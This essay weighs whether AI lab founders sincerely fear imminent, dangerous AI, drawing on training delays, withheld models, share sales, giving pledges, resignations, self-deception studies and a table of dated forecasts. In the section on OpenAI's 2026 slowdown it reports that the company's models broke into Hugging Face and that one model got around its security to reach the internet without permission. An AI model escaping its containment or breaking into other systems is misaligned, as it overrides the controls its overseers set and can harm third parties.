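Amodei's critics mostly complained that the sacrifice was too small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a computer model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate the effect of the six-week delay. The result was that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues while pretraining waits. Lifland thought this figure slightly too low. He expected more from the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up throughout takeoff.

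Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence. They found that waiting periods achieve little because researchers can carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed a different approach, which is to move most computing power from making AI more capable to other uses, such as safety research and serving customers.

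| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks to fully automated AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on computing power for capability research | About a year to an "intelligence explosion" | Larsen and Dean |

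The mathematician Olle Häggström reached a more generous figure, 84 days, and was still appalled. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he counted six waits of 14 days, assuming that six more generations of Claude would pass before Anthropic lost control and that no progress would happen during the waits. He thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should stop, whatever rivals do.

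Amodei has said that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Suppose again that two years would lower it by ten percentage points, and that each day counts equally. A 37-day delay would then lower it by about 0.5 points, saving 40 million lives in expectation, and a three-day delay would save about three million. So the small measures are well worth taking if AI is as dangerous as Amodei says, provided rivals don't use the time to overtake.

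The same sum makes it hard to see why he stopped at 14 days. A 60-day wait would be worth more than three times as much, and Anthropic could sell the new model throughout. The wait would slow its research, and Amodei can reply that a company that waited alone for 60 days after every model would soon stop leading, but he didn't try 30 days either. Larsen and Dean's cap would reduce a company's lead more than its income, since it could rent the freed computers to customers. A founder who cared much more about danger than about winning ought to find that attractive.

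In January Anthropic will have to start training or wait longer. Suppose a founder who fears AI has a 25% chance of extending the delay, and one who doesn't has a 5% chance. An extension would then raise a reader's confidence in Amodei's fear from 50% to 83%, while a start on schedule would lower it only to 44%. The 5% may now be too low, because the rise in the shares gives a founder who doesn't fear AI a reason to extend the delay. A start on schedule would be more informative if Anthropic published the standard it had set itself and outside evaluators confirmed that the company had met it. Knowing what the company used its computers for during the delay, and whether the 100 staff are still working on safety by the summer, would also help.

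### Models that Anthropic held back

Delaying a finished model costs a company more than delaying one it hasn't built yet, because customers would pay for the finished model at once. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's claim that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz himself thinks the company sometimes does the right thing at a short-term cost, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice.

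Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and kept it private, partly because its leaders feared that releasing it would set off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and had about 100 million users within two months. Claude went on sale the following March. Holding Claude back may have been the most expensive decision Anthropic has made, but hardly anyone in 2022 expected a chatbot to become so popular, so its leaders probably thought they were giving up much less. The decision is still good evidence that they were afraid, since a start-up without a product usually wants all the attention it can get.

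In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system. It gave access to about fifty organisations, many of which make or maintain widely used software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. It also offered them up to $100 million of free use. Nine weeks later it released Fable 5, the restricted public version. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $30 billion a year that April. If a general release would have raised that by 10%, the nine-week wait cost it about $500 million in revenue.

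Sceptics had two other explanations. One was that calling a product too dangerous to sell is memorable advertising, which people had accused OpenAI of in 2019, when it initially withheld the full version of GPT-2. The other was that Anthropic might have struggled to serve a large new model to everyone, because it was short of computers that spring and was limiting heavy users at busy times. Later in April the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to about seventy more organisations, partly because some officials doubted the company had the computing power, so by then the restraint wasn't entirely Anthropic's choice.

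If the company had only been short of computers, it could have raised its prices or kept a waiting list. Giving access to the firms that maintain browsers and operating systems makes more sense as a way to prevent cyberattacks. But safety, publicity and scarcity were all reasons for a limited release, so the release is only weak evidence of whether the founders were frightened or cynical.

Holding back Mythos also guarded against hackers rather than self-improving AI, as did the later restrictions on Fable 5. Anthropic's own researchers could use Mythos while most customers couldn't, so the decision may even have helped the company extend its lead.

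### Saying no to the Pentagon

Anthropic took a much clearer risk in February 2026, in the dispute that led Trump to order federal agencies to stop using its technology. It had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and insisted that the military not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human. The Pentagon set a deadline and threatened to label the company a supply chain risk, a designation normally meant for firms tied to foreign adversaries, or to force it to cooperate under a law written for national emergencies. Amodei still refused, and the Pentagon applied the designation.

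The contract was worth only 1.4% of a year's revenue at the time, but the designation put far more revenue at risk, because companies that work for the military might have to drop Claude too. In a court filing that March, Anthropic's finance chief said the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

As with the November delay, the public rewarded the decision. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store within days, and Anthropic's revenue kept growing fast. Amodei could have expected some goodwill from customers and staff, but hardly enough to outweigh a fight with the federal government. OpenAI made the easier choice, signing its own agreement with the Pentagon hours later. Altman said it contained the same protections, then admitted that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and changed it.

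This is the best evidence that Amodei will risk a lot of money over how people use AI. It is less direct evidence that he fears extinction, since someone who thought superintelligence was a fantasy could still object to mass surveillance and unreliable weapons. But in his essays he treats AI-powered tyranny as one of the main ways humanity could permanently lose control of its future, and he acted as though he believed that part of the danger claim.

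### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team for "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI far cleverer than people. It said superintelligence could arrive that decade and could lead to human extinction. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to the problem over four years. Sutskever and another researcher, Jan Leike, led the team.

The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computers OpenAI had secured by then. If OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of the total. Even so, the company doesn't seem to have delivered it. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. Farrow and Marantz later wrote in *The New Yorker* that, according to four people who had worked on the team or closely with it, the team got between 1%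 and 2% of the company's computing power, much of it on the oldest chips. Even if OpenAI had planned to spread the 20% evenly over four years, that share would be well short of the 5% due in the first year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year into its four-year task.

OpenAI got benefits such as praise and eager recruits as soon as it announced the pledge. The sacrifice would have come later, when the team needed chips that could have been serving customers. A founder who didn't believe in the danger would therefore make the promise and neglect it, much as OpenAI did, though a founder who believed in the danger but was slow to act might do the same. Competition was fierce, but a company that thought extinction possible within the decade should have been able to spare more than 2% of its computing power to prevent it.

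### After the agents broke out

OpenAI behaved better in the summer of 2026, though it was under much more pressure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the company's slowdown that August. Its models had broken into Hugging Face in July, and tests suggested that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. At that level, a model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets with little guidance. OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the break-in, but it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level.

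OpenAI's written safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, already required the company to have safeguards while developing such a model, whether or not it planned to release the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules. OpenAI kept its promise when doing so was inconvenient, and it applied the rule on a suspicion when it could have waited for proof.

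Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI halted reinforcement learning (a stage of training by trial and error) for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. The company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while smaller ones continued. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, added that it shifted resources towards safety. In September it again delayed training its most powerful models because one of them had got around its security to reach the internet without permission, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

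But OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after saying that it couldn't rule out Critical abilities. It may have finished the safeguards in that time, but four weeks is a short delay for a model that might have been able to attack hardened targets by itself. The launch also drew business customers from Anthropic to OpenAI. Eight days after the launch, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals.

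Siddiqui also reported that demand for Astra had left OpenAI so short of computers that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company in that position gains something by training less, because it can use the chips to serve customers. That benefit can't explain the August pause, which came before the launch, but it would have made the September pause less of a sacrifice.

OpenAI may have given up about as much time as Anthropic did that autumn. Its sacrifice is weaker evidence of what Altman believes, because a company whose software has broken into another firm has to fix its security whether or not it fears superintelligence. Lawyers, customers and the government would have demanded it. Anthropic had no comparable emergency in November, so a cynical founder in Amodei's position would have found it easier to carry on.

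### DeepMind's bid for independence

Hassabis and his co-founders tried to limit Google's power over DeepMind. When they sold the company to Google in 2014, they got Google to agree to an ethics board and to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use. Google never revealed who sat on the board. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that DeepMind had spent years negotiating for a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because its leaders thought that no single company should control the powerful AI they hoped to build. Google ended the talks that spring.

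DeepMind had negotiated privately, so it can't have meant the negotiations as publicity. Heads of subsidiaries often want more freedom from the parent company, but they don't usually ask for a structure that would also restrict their own use of the technology. This is decent evidence that Hassabis took AGI seriously and worried about who would control it, but it isn't evidence of much sacrifice. DeepMind was losing hundreds of millions of pounds a year and needed Google's money, and when Google refused, Hassabis stayed. Two years later he took charge of Google's combined AI laboratories as the company rushed to catch up with ChatGPT.

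Hassabis could argue that he had more influence inside Google than he would have had outside it, but that influence has had limits. In February 2025 Google dropped its public promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, and Hassabis signed the post explaining the change. A month later Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, weeks before publishing a full safety report. Sixty British politicians accused it of breaking a commitment made at a summit in Seoul. A company the size of Google could easily publish a report on time, so the delay is harder to excuse than refusing to pause.

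### Safety staff at Meta and xAI

Meta has given up the least. It broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the members to work on new products. In 2025 NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of its products' risks to privacy and society. In a framework published that year, Meta promised to stop developing any model that posed a catastrophic risk it couldn't reduce, but it hasn't announced stopping one. It planned to spend more than $100 billion on data centres and other equipment in 2026. A critic can call this reckless, but it is consistent with what Zuckerberg says, because he has never claimed to be very afraid.

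Musk has no such defence. The *Washington Post* reported in February 2026 that xAI's safety team had consisted of two or three people for most of the previous year, and a former employee told *The Verge* that safety was "a dead org" at the company. xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a final safety framework, which it published in August. In July it released Grok 4, then its best model, without the safety report that its main competitors normally published. The following winter, people used Grok to make very large numbers of sexualised images of real women, and some of children, before xAI restricted it.

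In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ for safety, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. None of the five scored above a D for its plans to control superintelligence. The institute had organised the pause letter that Musk, xAI's founder, signed in 2023, so it had no obvious reason to mark his company down.

Musk answers that conventional safety work teaches AI to lie, and that an AI built to seek the truth will find humanity too interesting to destroy. If he believes that, he may see Grok itself as his safety programme, but he would still need people to check whether the theory works. Ten more researchers at $2 million a year each would cost $20 million, a trivial sum beside the billions xAI has spent on chips. Musk puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 10 to 20%, and even 10% means 800 million expected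 deaths, so the researchers would be worth hiring for a tiny chance of finding a fatal mistake. Competition can't explain why xAI hasn't hired them, because so small an expense wouldn't have slowed it down, and this makes it hard to believe that Musk is acting on his fear.

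## What do founders and staff do with their own money and careers?

Founders can blame rivals and investors for much of what their companies do, but they decide for themselves what to do with their own money. Employees are also free to sell their shares, give them away or resign. These choices should be better evidence of what people believe than a company's products are, but most of them are consistent with several beliefs.

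### Hold or sell?

Take an employee with the same credences as the founder described near the start. She can keep a dollar in her company's shares or move it into savings. Suppose the shares would halve without a takeoff and rise tenfold after a good one:

| Outcome | Credence | A dollar in shares becomes | A dollar in savings becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No takeoff | 50% | $0.50 | $1 |
| Good takeoff | 30% | $10 | $1 |
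| Catastrophe | 20% | Nothing | Nothing |

On average the shares are worth $3.25 and the savings 80 cents, so she should keep the shares. But after a good takeoff, most things might be so cheap that an extra dollar would hardly improve her life. If she values a dollar in that world at only five cents, the shares are worth 40 cents to her and the savings about 52 cents, so she should sell, even though her forecast of takeoff hasn't changed. The break-even value is about nine cents.

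A shareholder's fear of catastrophe doesn't affect whether she sells or keeps her shares, because she gets nothing either way if everyone dies. The exception is that fear might make her want to spend money sooner, and selling shares is one way to get it. Share sales are therefore weak evidence about the imminence claim and almost no evidence about the danger claim.

Anthropic's seven co-founders each sold about 3.38 million shares in the November listing, for about $280 million, and kept at least 237 million shares, according to *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Amodei sold about 1.4% of his holding. The proceeds are enough to make him secure for life, so he had reason to sell whether he expected the remaining shares to soar or collapse. Selling half would have been much harder to reconcile with a belief in imminent takeoff.

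Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks*, suggested that the founders had seen "the writing on the wall", though he conceded that nobody can determine their motives. The timing doesn't support him, because in August The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* had already described a plan for such sales. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) notes that the founders got the $83 offer price, while the first public buyers paid $111.50. Each founder received about $96 million less than the same shares would have sold for later that morning. The price fell below $83 within a week, but Fortune reported that by 4 December it was about 45% above the offer price.

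Employees had chances to sell much earlier. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy up to 20% of the shares of staff with at least two years at the company, up to $2 million each (The Decoder, *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*). In February 2026 outside investors were ready to buy $5 billion to $6 billion of staff shares at a company valuation of $350 billion (TechBriefly, 2026). The sale fell short of the $6 billion investors wanted because employees kept their shares ahead of the listing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic completes an employee tender offer at a $350B valuation*. OpenAI's current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, although the company had authorised sales of up to $10.3 billion.

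Staff at both companies sold less than they could have. Critics cite the sales as a sign that insiders doubt takeoff, but by the same reasoning, the shares they kept should count slightly the other way. This is weak evidence, because anyone who expected an ordinary, successful stock market listing would also have waited for it, and Anthropic's valuation rose more than fourfold between February and November. By then its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion in equity, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). That is an average of about $44 million each. People with that much money in one company have good reason to sell some of it, whatever they think about AI.

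### Giving it away

Anthropic's co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. A founder with $20 billion who kept the promise would still have $4 billion. In its prospectus, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (quoted in Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*), so the founders can change their minds at any time.

Very rich people with quite different views about AI promise to give away much of their wealth. Zuckerberg pledged 99% of his Facebook shares in 2015, the year before he called fear of an AI takeover hysterical. Altman signed the Giving Pledge, a promise by billionaires to donate most of their wealth, in 2024. Such a pledge is therefore hardly evidence that someone fears AI. Amodei's stated reason has more to do with timing. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) quotes his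 worry about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", which is more pressing for someone who expects AI to create enormous fortunes soon.

Amodei has already given some shares away. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 4.6 million shares he used to own are now in donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. They were worth about $380 million at the offer price, more than the shares he sold for himself. He can't take them back, so they are better evidence of his intention to be generous than the pledge is. But donor-advised funds have no deadline for making grants. Someone who expects powerful AI within a year or two, and thinks money could make it safer, should want the money spent before then. If most of it is still in the funds in 2028, either Amodei was less sure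 of his dates than he sounded or he didn't think the money would help.

Anthropic's founders are giving up money but keeping power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share, held by the founders' own company, that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters but no right to profits. Sataua explains that each founder keeps a say over that share as long as they hold on to 2% of the ordinary shares they had at the listing, so they could give away the rest. A separate trust can appoint most of the board. This arrangement would suit someone who expects takeoff, because controlling the company could then matter far more than being paid by it. It would also suit any founder who likes being in charge. Zuckerberg, for example, secured control of Facebook's votes long before he took an interest in superintelligence.

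About half of Anthropic's staff have also joined a donation scheme. Canelakes cites an estimate that they have pledged about $23 billion in shares, roughly a tenth of what staff reportedly hold. For each share that longer-serving employees pledge, the company adds three, so giving up $1 sends $4 to charity. That match could appeal strongly to someone with no fear of AI. Many early employees also came from effective altruism, a movement whose members often give away much of their income, and some would have donated even if they had made their money in banking.

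### Altman's missing stake

Altman's lack of OpenAI shares makes it hard to argue that he predicts takeoff to raise their value. He told the Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in the company, and it gave him none when it restructured in October 2025. A year before the restructuring, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was discussing a 7% stake for him, which would have been worth $35 billion at the company's later valuation of $500 billion. Brockman has a stake worth almost $30 billion, so OpenAI's history as a nonprofit didn't prevent its leaders from becoming rich.

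Altman can still profit indirectly from OpenAI. In June 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* put his other investments at $2.8 billion or more, and some of those companies do business with OpenAI. He was a large shareholder in Reddit, for example, when it agreed to supply OpenAI with data. Having no equity also made him look disinterested in front of Congress. Someone who wanted power or a place in history more than money might well turn down the shares, though he would have to think OpenAI would be important.

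Some of Sam Altman's investments look odd for a believer in imminent takeoff. In 2021 he put $375 million into Helion, which is trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion, and he put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, which wants to add ten years to healthy human life. A superintelligence might solve both problems without his help. But he made these investments before ChatGPT, when he probably expected takeoff to be further off. Helion could also make sense as a bet on AI, because AI companies would be eager to buy cheap electricity.

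### Bunkers and pensions

In 2016 Altman told *The New Yorker* that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and land in Big Sur that he could fly to. He was worried about an engineered virus and nuclear war as well as AI. In 2023 he said that none of this would help "if AGI goes wrong". He is surely right, so these preparations are poor evidence that he fears superintelligence. Zuckerberg is the least frightened of the founders, yet in 2023 *Wired* reported that he was building an underground shelter of about 5,000 square feet in Hawaii.

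Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) reports that in 2023 Sutskever told OpenAI researchers, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." The bunker was meant to protect the scientists from people who might want to seize the technology, and would not have protected them from the technology itself. If he was serious, the remark is good evidence for the imminence claim, because it means he thought AGI was close enough to plan for and valuable enough for governments to fight over. He was speaking to colleagues, so the remark wouldn't have helped raise money.

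The evidence on retirement savings is anecdotal, and the clearest examples come from people who don't run AI companies. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told *The Atlantic* in 2025 that he wasn't saving for retirement because he didn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expected everything to be automated before he could draw a pension. Soares was thinking mainly of disaster and Hendrycks mainly of automation, so a lack of retirement savings doesn't show which of the two a person expects.

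Musk said on a podcast in January 2026 that people shouldn't worry about saving for retirement, because in 10 or 20 years it wouldn't matter. Two months earlier, Tesla's shareholders had approved a ten-year pay plan for him worth up to $1 trillion. Musk said he wanted the votes that came with the shares, so that nobody could remove him after he had built an army of robots. That could reconcile the pay plan with his advice about saving, since someone who expected money to lose its importance could still care a great deal about who controlled the robots, though someone who simply wanted the money might give the same explanation.

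### Leaving and staying

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecast AI progress at OpenAI, resigned in 2024. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, which Alexander says could have cost him $2 million. After journalists reported on the clause, OpenAI dropped it and he kept his shares, but he couldn't have known this would happen when he refused.

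Kokotajlo's refusal works much like Spence's degree, because it cost him less than it would have cost someone who didn't share his fears. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. If he expected that to happen before he could spend the money, $2 million would be worth only $400,000 to him in expectation (20% of $2 million). A colleague who saw no danger would have risked the full amount and had less reason to speak out. So his choice is strong evidence that he believes what he says.

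Alexander thinks Jacob Coxon also gave up millions of dollars in equity when he left Anthropic in September 2026. Coxon spoke at the protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing. By then he no longer worked there or had shares to promote, so the marketing theory can't easily explain his warning. Alexander cites people like Coxon and Kokotajlo to argue that those who leave AI companies are as worried as those who stay. That comparison is biased because people who leave after they stop worrying about AI rarely make the news.

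Resignations can't settle what founders believe, as Evan Hubinger's decision to stay at Anthropic shows. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reports that he still works on safety there, although his estimate of the danger echoes Coxon's warning. Two people at the same company can have similar fears but disagree about whether they would do more good by staying or leaving. Hubinger's pay may also make staying easier, but we can't tell from his decision how much it matters to him.

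A resignation is at best indirect evidence about the founder who stayed, but it is still useful because people who leave in anger have a strong reason to expose hypocrisy. If Amodei had privately told colleagues that talk of extinction was nonsense, Coxon would have been an obvious person to reveal it. Coxon instead accused the company of recklessness. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said in an interview for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed", but he didn't suggest that its founders were pretending to be afraid.

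Those founders once resigned too. Former employees told Nolan that the seven left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough, though some said personal conflict between Altman and Amodei was also a reason. They left a leading lab for a company with no product, and in 2021 they could hardly have counted on making $20 billion each. This is fairly good evidence that they were worried at the time. But people also leave because they want to run their own company, and unlike Coxon, the founders went on building the technology.

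### What the filings will show

Now that Anthropic is public, some of this guesswork will become unnecessary. US law requires a listed company's directors and senior officers to report trades and gifts of its shares within two business days, so outsiders will be able to see whether Dario and Daniela Amodei are keeping their pledge. Novaknown found that none of the eight people at Anthropic covered by these rules had reported an open-market sale by 26 November. Up to 315 million shares held by staff and other insiders became eligible for sale on the first day of trading, but ordinary employees don't have to report their trades, so we may never learn which of them sold.

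Most other shares are subject to lock-ups, which are agreements not to sell for a set period after a listing. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives the first release dates as 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February, with a much larger release after the company's annual results. The founders can sell 29% of their shares from about the middle of May 2027, and the rest by that November at the latest. Each founder's 29% is about 69 million shares, worth $5.7 billion at the offer price.

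Suppose 5% of founders who expected takeoff within a few years would sell that whole 29% in the first month, compared with 30% of founders who didn't expect it. If Amodei sold it all in that month, a reader who began with a 50% probability that he expects takeoff within a few years should lower it to about 14%. If he didn't, the reader should raise it only to about 58%. The date he decided to sell also matters, because executives often schedule sales months in advance to avoid accusations of insider trading. A sale in May may therefore reflect what he expected in January.

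| What a founder does once he can sell | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| Predicts takeoff loudly, then sells heavily and keeps the cash | The cynical reading |
| Gives shares away quickly, and the money soon reaches safety research | Sincerity about the danger |
| Keeps nearly all his shares and gives little | Sincere belief in imminence, but idle belief in the danger |
| Sells a little each quarter and gives a little each year | None of them |

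The third pattern would also fit a greedy founder who expected ordinary growth. Motivated belief isn't in the table because a founder who has talked himself into expecting takeoff will trade the same way as a sincere one. The reports also won't cover every founder. Musk and Zuckerberg have to report their trades in SpaceX and Meta, but Altman and Sutskever can buy, sell or give away shares in OpenAI and SSI without telling the public, because both companies are still private.

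## Could the founders believe it because it pays to believe it?

Share trades and private emails can reveal that a founder is lying, but they can't show whether a founder sincerely believes something because of the evidence or because the belief is useful. But economists have studied how people come to believe what benefits them, and the founders have made enough dated forecasts for us to check whether their expectations respond to events.

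### Believing your own pitch

The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves because it makes them better at deceiving others, since someone who believes his own exaggeration has no lie to hide. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested this idea by giving 288 people an intelligence test. Half of them then learned that they could earn €15 by persuading other participants, who played employers, that they had done well. Before meeting any employers, everyone privately estimated the chance that they were in the top two of their group of four, under a payment scheme that rewarded honest answers.

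People who expected to do some persuading put their chance at 62% on average, compared with 57.8% for the rest. The true average has to be 50%, so both groups were overconfident. The difference was barely significant, and it isn't significant without one unusually modest participant. But the gap was larger in a second experiment with 400 people, at 60.8% against 54.4%.

Schwardmann and van der Weele also tested whether the extra confidence helped the candidates. Before the interviews, a computer gave each candidate a hint about their performance that was right three times in four, so some people became more confident by luck. Each extra percentage point of confidence raised the employers' estimate of a candidate by about 0.3 points. The researchers found no such benefit when employers had first taken a short lesson in spotting lies. In a separate experiment, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020)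 found that people who expected to persuade others also looked for information about themselves in ways that made good news more likely.

Competitive debaters have more practice at persuading people than laboratory volunteers do. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, where organisers assign each team a side at random and give it 15 minutes to prepare. Just before speaking, the debaters estimated how likely certain factual statements were to be true, and could win money for accuracy. Debaters on opposite sides had held the same views on average at the start of the tournament. After preparing, their estimates were 7.2 percentage points apart, with each side leaning towards whatever helped its case. The two sides were also 5.9 points apart on which side would win the same debate in other rooms.

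The effect was only about a fifth as large as the average in laboratory studies, and it hardly changed how debaters divided money between charities. But it survived an hour of listening to the other side. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no significant difference either. This weakens a common defence of the founders, that people who have staked a fortune on a forecast must have checked it carefully. (€50 is hardly a fortune, of course.)

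We can't extrapolate from a seven-point shift to the effect of ten years of pitching to investors. A shift of that size would raise a credence of 50% to 57%, which wouldn't turn a sceptic into a believer, and founders also get evidence from whether their models improve. But the effect could be larger for founders, because they chose their side and have thousands of employees who agree with them, whereas debaters know that theirs was assigned by coin toss. Schwardmann and colleagues traced part of the effect to debaters spending their preparation time on arguments for their own side, and Amodei and Altman have had much longer to collect arguments for building AI.

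If founders do persuade themselves, it should affect some of their beliefs more than others. They tell investors that powerful AI is close and recruits that their company will build it more safely than its rivals, but they rarely have to persuade anyone that the world would be safer without their company. So we should be most suspicious of their claims that powerful AI is close and that a careful builder lowers the risk. The belief that AI is dangerous is less comfortable to talk yourself into, although it helps a founder who wants his work to matter.

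### Who becomes a founder

Founders may also have been unusually confident before they pitched to anyone. *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) surveyed 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners. Earlier research suggested that fewer than half of such businesses would last five years under the same owner. Yet 81% of the owners put their own chance of success at seven in ten or better, and 33% put it at ten in ten. On average, they gave themselves 8.1 chances in ten but gave other businesses like theirs 5.9. Poorly prepared owners were as optimistic as well-prepared ones.

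These people weren't gambling idly. At least half of them worked 60 hours a week or more, and most had invested over $10,000 of 1980s money. Hard work and a large personal stake therefore tell us that a founder is committed, but not that he has judged the odds well. Cooper and colleagues questioned the owners after they had taken the plunge, so the survey can't separate people who started businesses because they were confident from people who became confident afterwards to justify the decision. Cooper and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. (Nearly half of the businesses were shops, which are a long way from an AI laboratory.)

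Selection can produce overconfident founders even if nobody deceives themselves. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% chance of AGI within ten years. A thousand capable people each estimate that chance honestly, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. About 23 of them will think AGI is at least 40% likely. If only those 23 start AI companies, every founder sincerely believes AGI is at least twice as likely as the evidence supports. Investors may then add to the effect by funding the founders who sound most certain.

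The same filter should make founders less worried about the danger of AI than equally well-informed people who decided against building it, even if the founders are honest about how worried they are. Someone who puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 80%, as Daniel Kokotajlo does, is unlikely to found a company that builds it.

### Promises that raise the money to keep them

A forecast about a technology can affect the technology. Researchers in the sociology of expectations study how promises attract the money and talent needed to fulfil them. According to Nerlich (2017), people who describe a future in a certain way prompt actions, such as investments, "which pull those futures into the present". A founder who raises $100 billion by predicting superintelligence can buy the computers that make his prediction more likely to come true.

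A financial stake in a belief isn't always enough to sustain it. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, interviewed people involved in transplanting animal organs into humans. In the early 1990s a leading British company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. Years later, surgeons and researchers who had shared that optimism found it naive, because the human immune system had presented more barriers than they expected. One surgeon who had watched those hopes fail still thought that stem cells wouldn't face the same level of difficulty. The enthusiasts were right about the technology but decades too early, since surgeons didn't transplant a gene-edited pig kidney into a living patient until 2024.

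Brown and Michael also explain why people may sound cautious in one setting and certain in another. They describe scientists as having two roles, researcher and entrepreneur, and argue that a scientist can move between them without feeling a contradiction. This fits Altman's June 2025 post, in which he announced takeoff as an entrepreneur might and then qualified the claim as a careful researcher would. He may have felt honest doing both.

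*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares the essays on AI's benefits that Altman and Amodei published within weeks of each other in 2024. Both men say they aren't prophets but go on to make prophecies. Both also make companies like theirs seem indispensable without presenting them as businesses. Barkett argues that rivals have good reason to sound different, so the resemblance probably owes something to the position they share. He adds that a chief executive who writes such an essay serves his existing interests and also helps create the role of humanity's guide to the future. But a close reading of two essays can't establish what Altman and Amodei believe, and two people who had seen the same evidence might also write similar essays.

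*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) defines "deep hype" as promises to transform civilisation that are set so vaguely in the future that nobody can check them, which keeps attention and investment flowing. Altman's remarks about the singularity fit that definition. But forecasts with dates can be checked, so a founder who knew he was exaggerating would be wise to avoid them.

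### The forecast record

Several founders have given dates anyway:

| Forecast | Made | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk: AI vastly smarter than humans | July 2020 | By July 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei: AI "could" pass for a well-educated person in an hour's conversation | August 2023 | August 2025 to August 2026 | Hit |
| Musk: AI "probably" smarter than the smartest human | April 2024 | End of 2025, or April 2026 at the latest | Missed |
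| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | March 2025 | June to September 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei: AI "may" write essentially all code | March 2025 | March 2026 | Missed |
| Zuckerberg: AI does "maybe half" the development on one project | April 2025 | April 2026 | Too vague to score |
| Hassabis: AGI in five to ten years | April 2025 | 2030 to 2035 | Not yet due |
| Altman: AI "likely" to produce novel insights | June 2025 | End of 2026 | Hit |
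| Altman: "plausible" that OpenAI has an intern-level AI researcher | October 2025 | September 2026 | Hit, by OpenAI's own measure |
| Musk: AI "might" be smarter than any human | January 2026 | End of 2026 | Unmet in early December |

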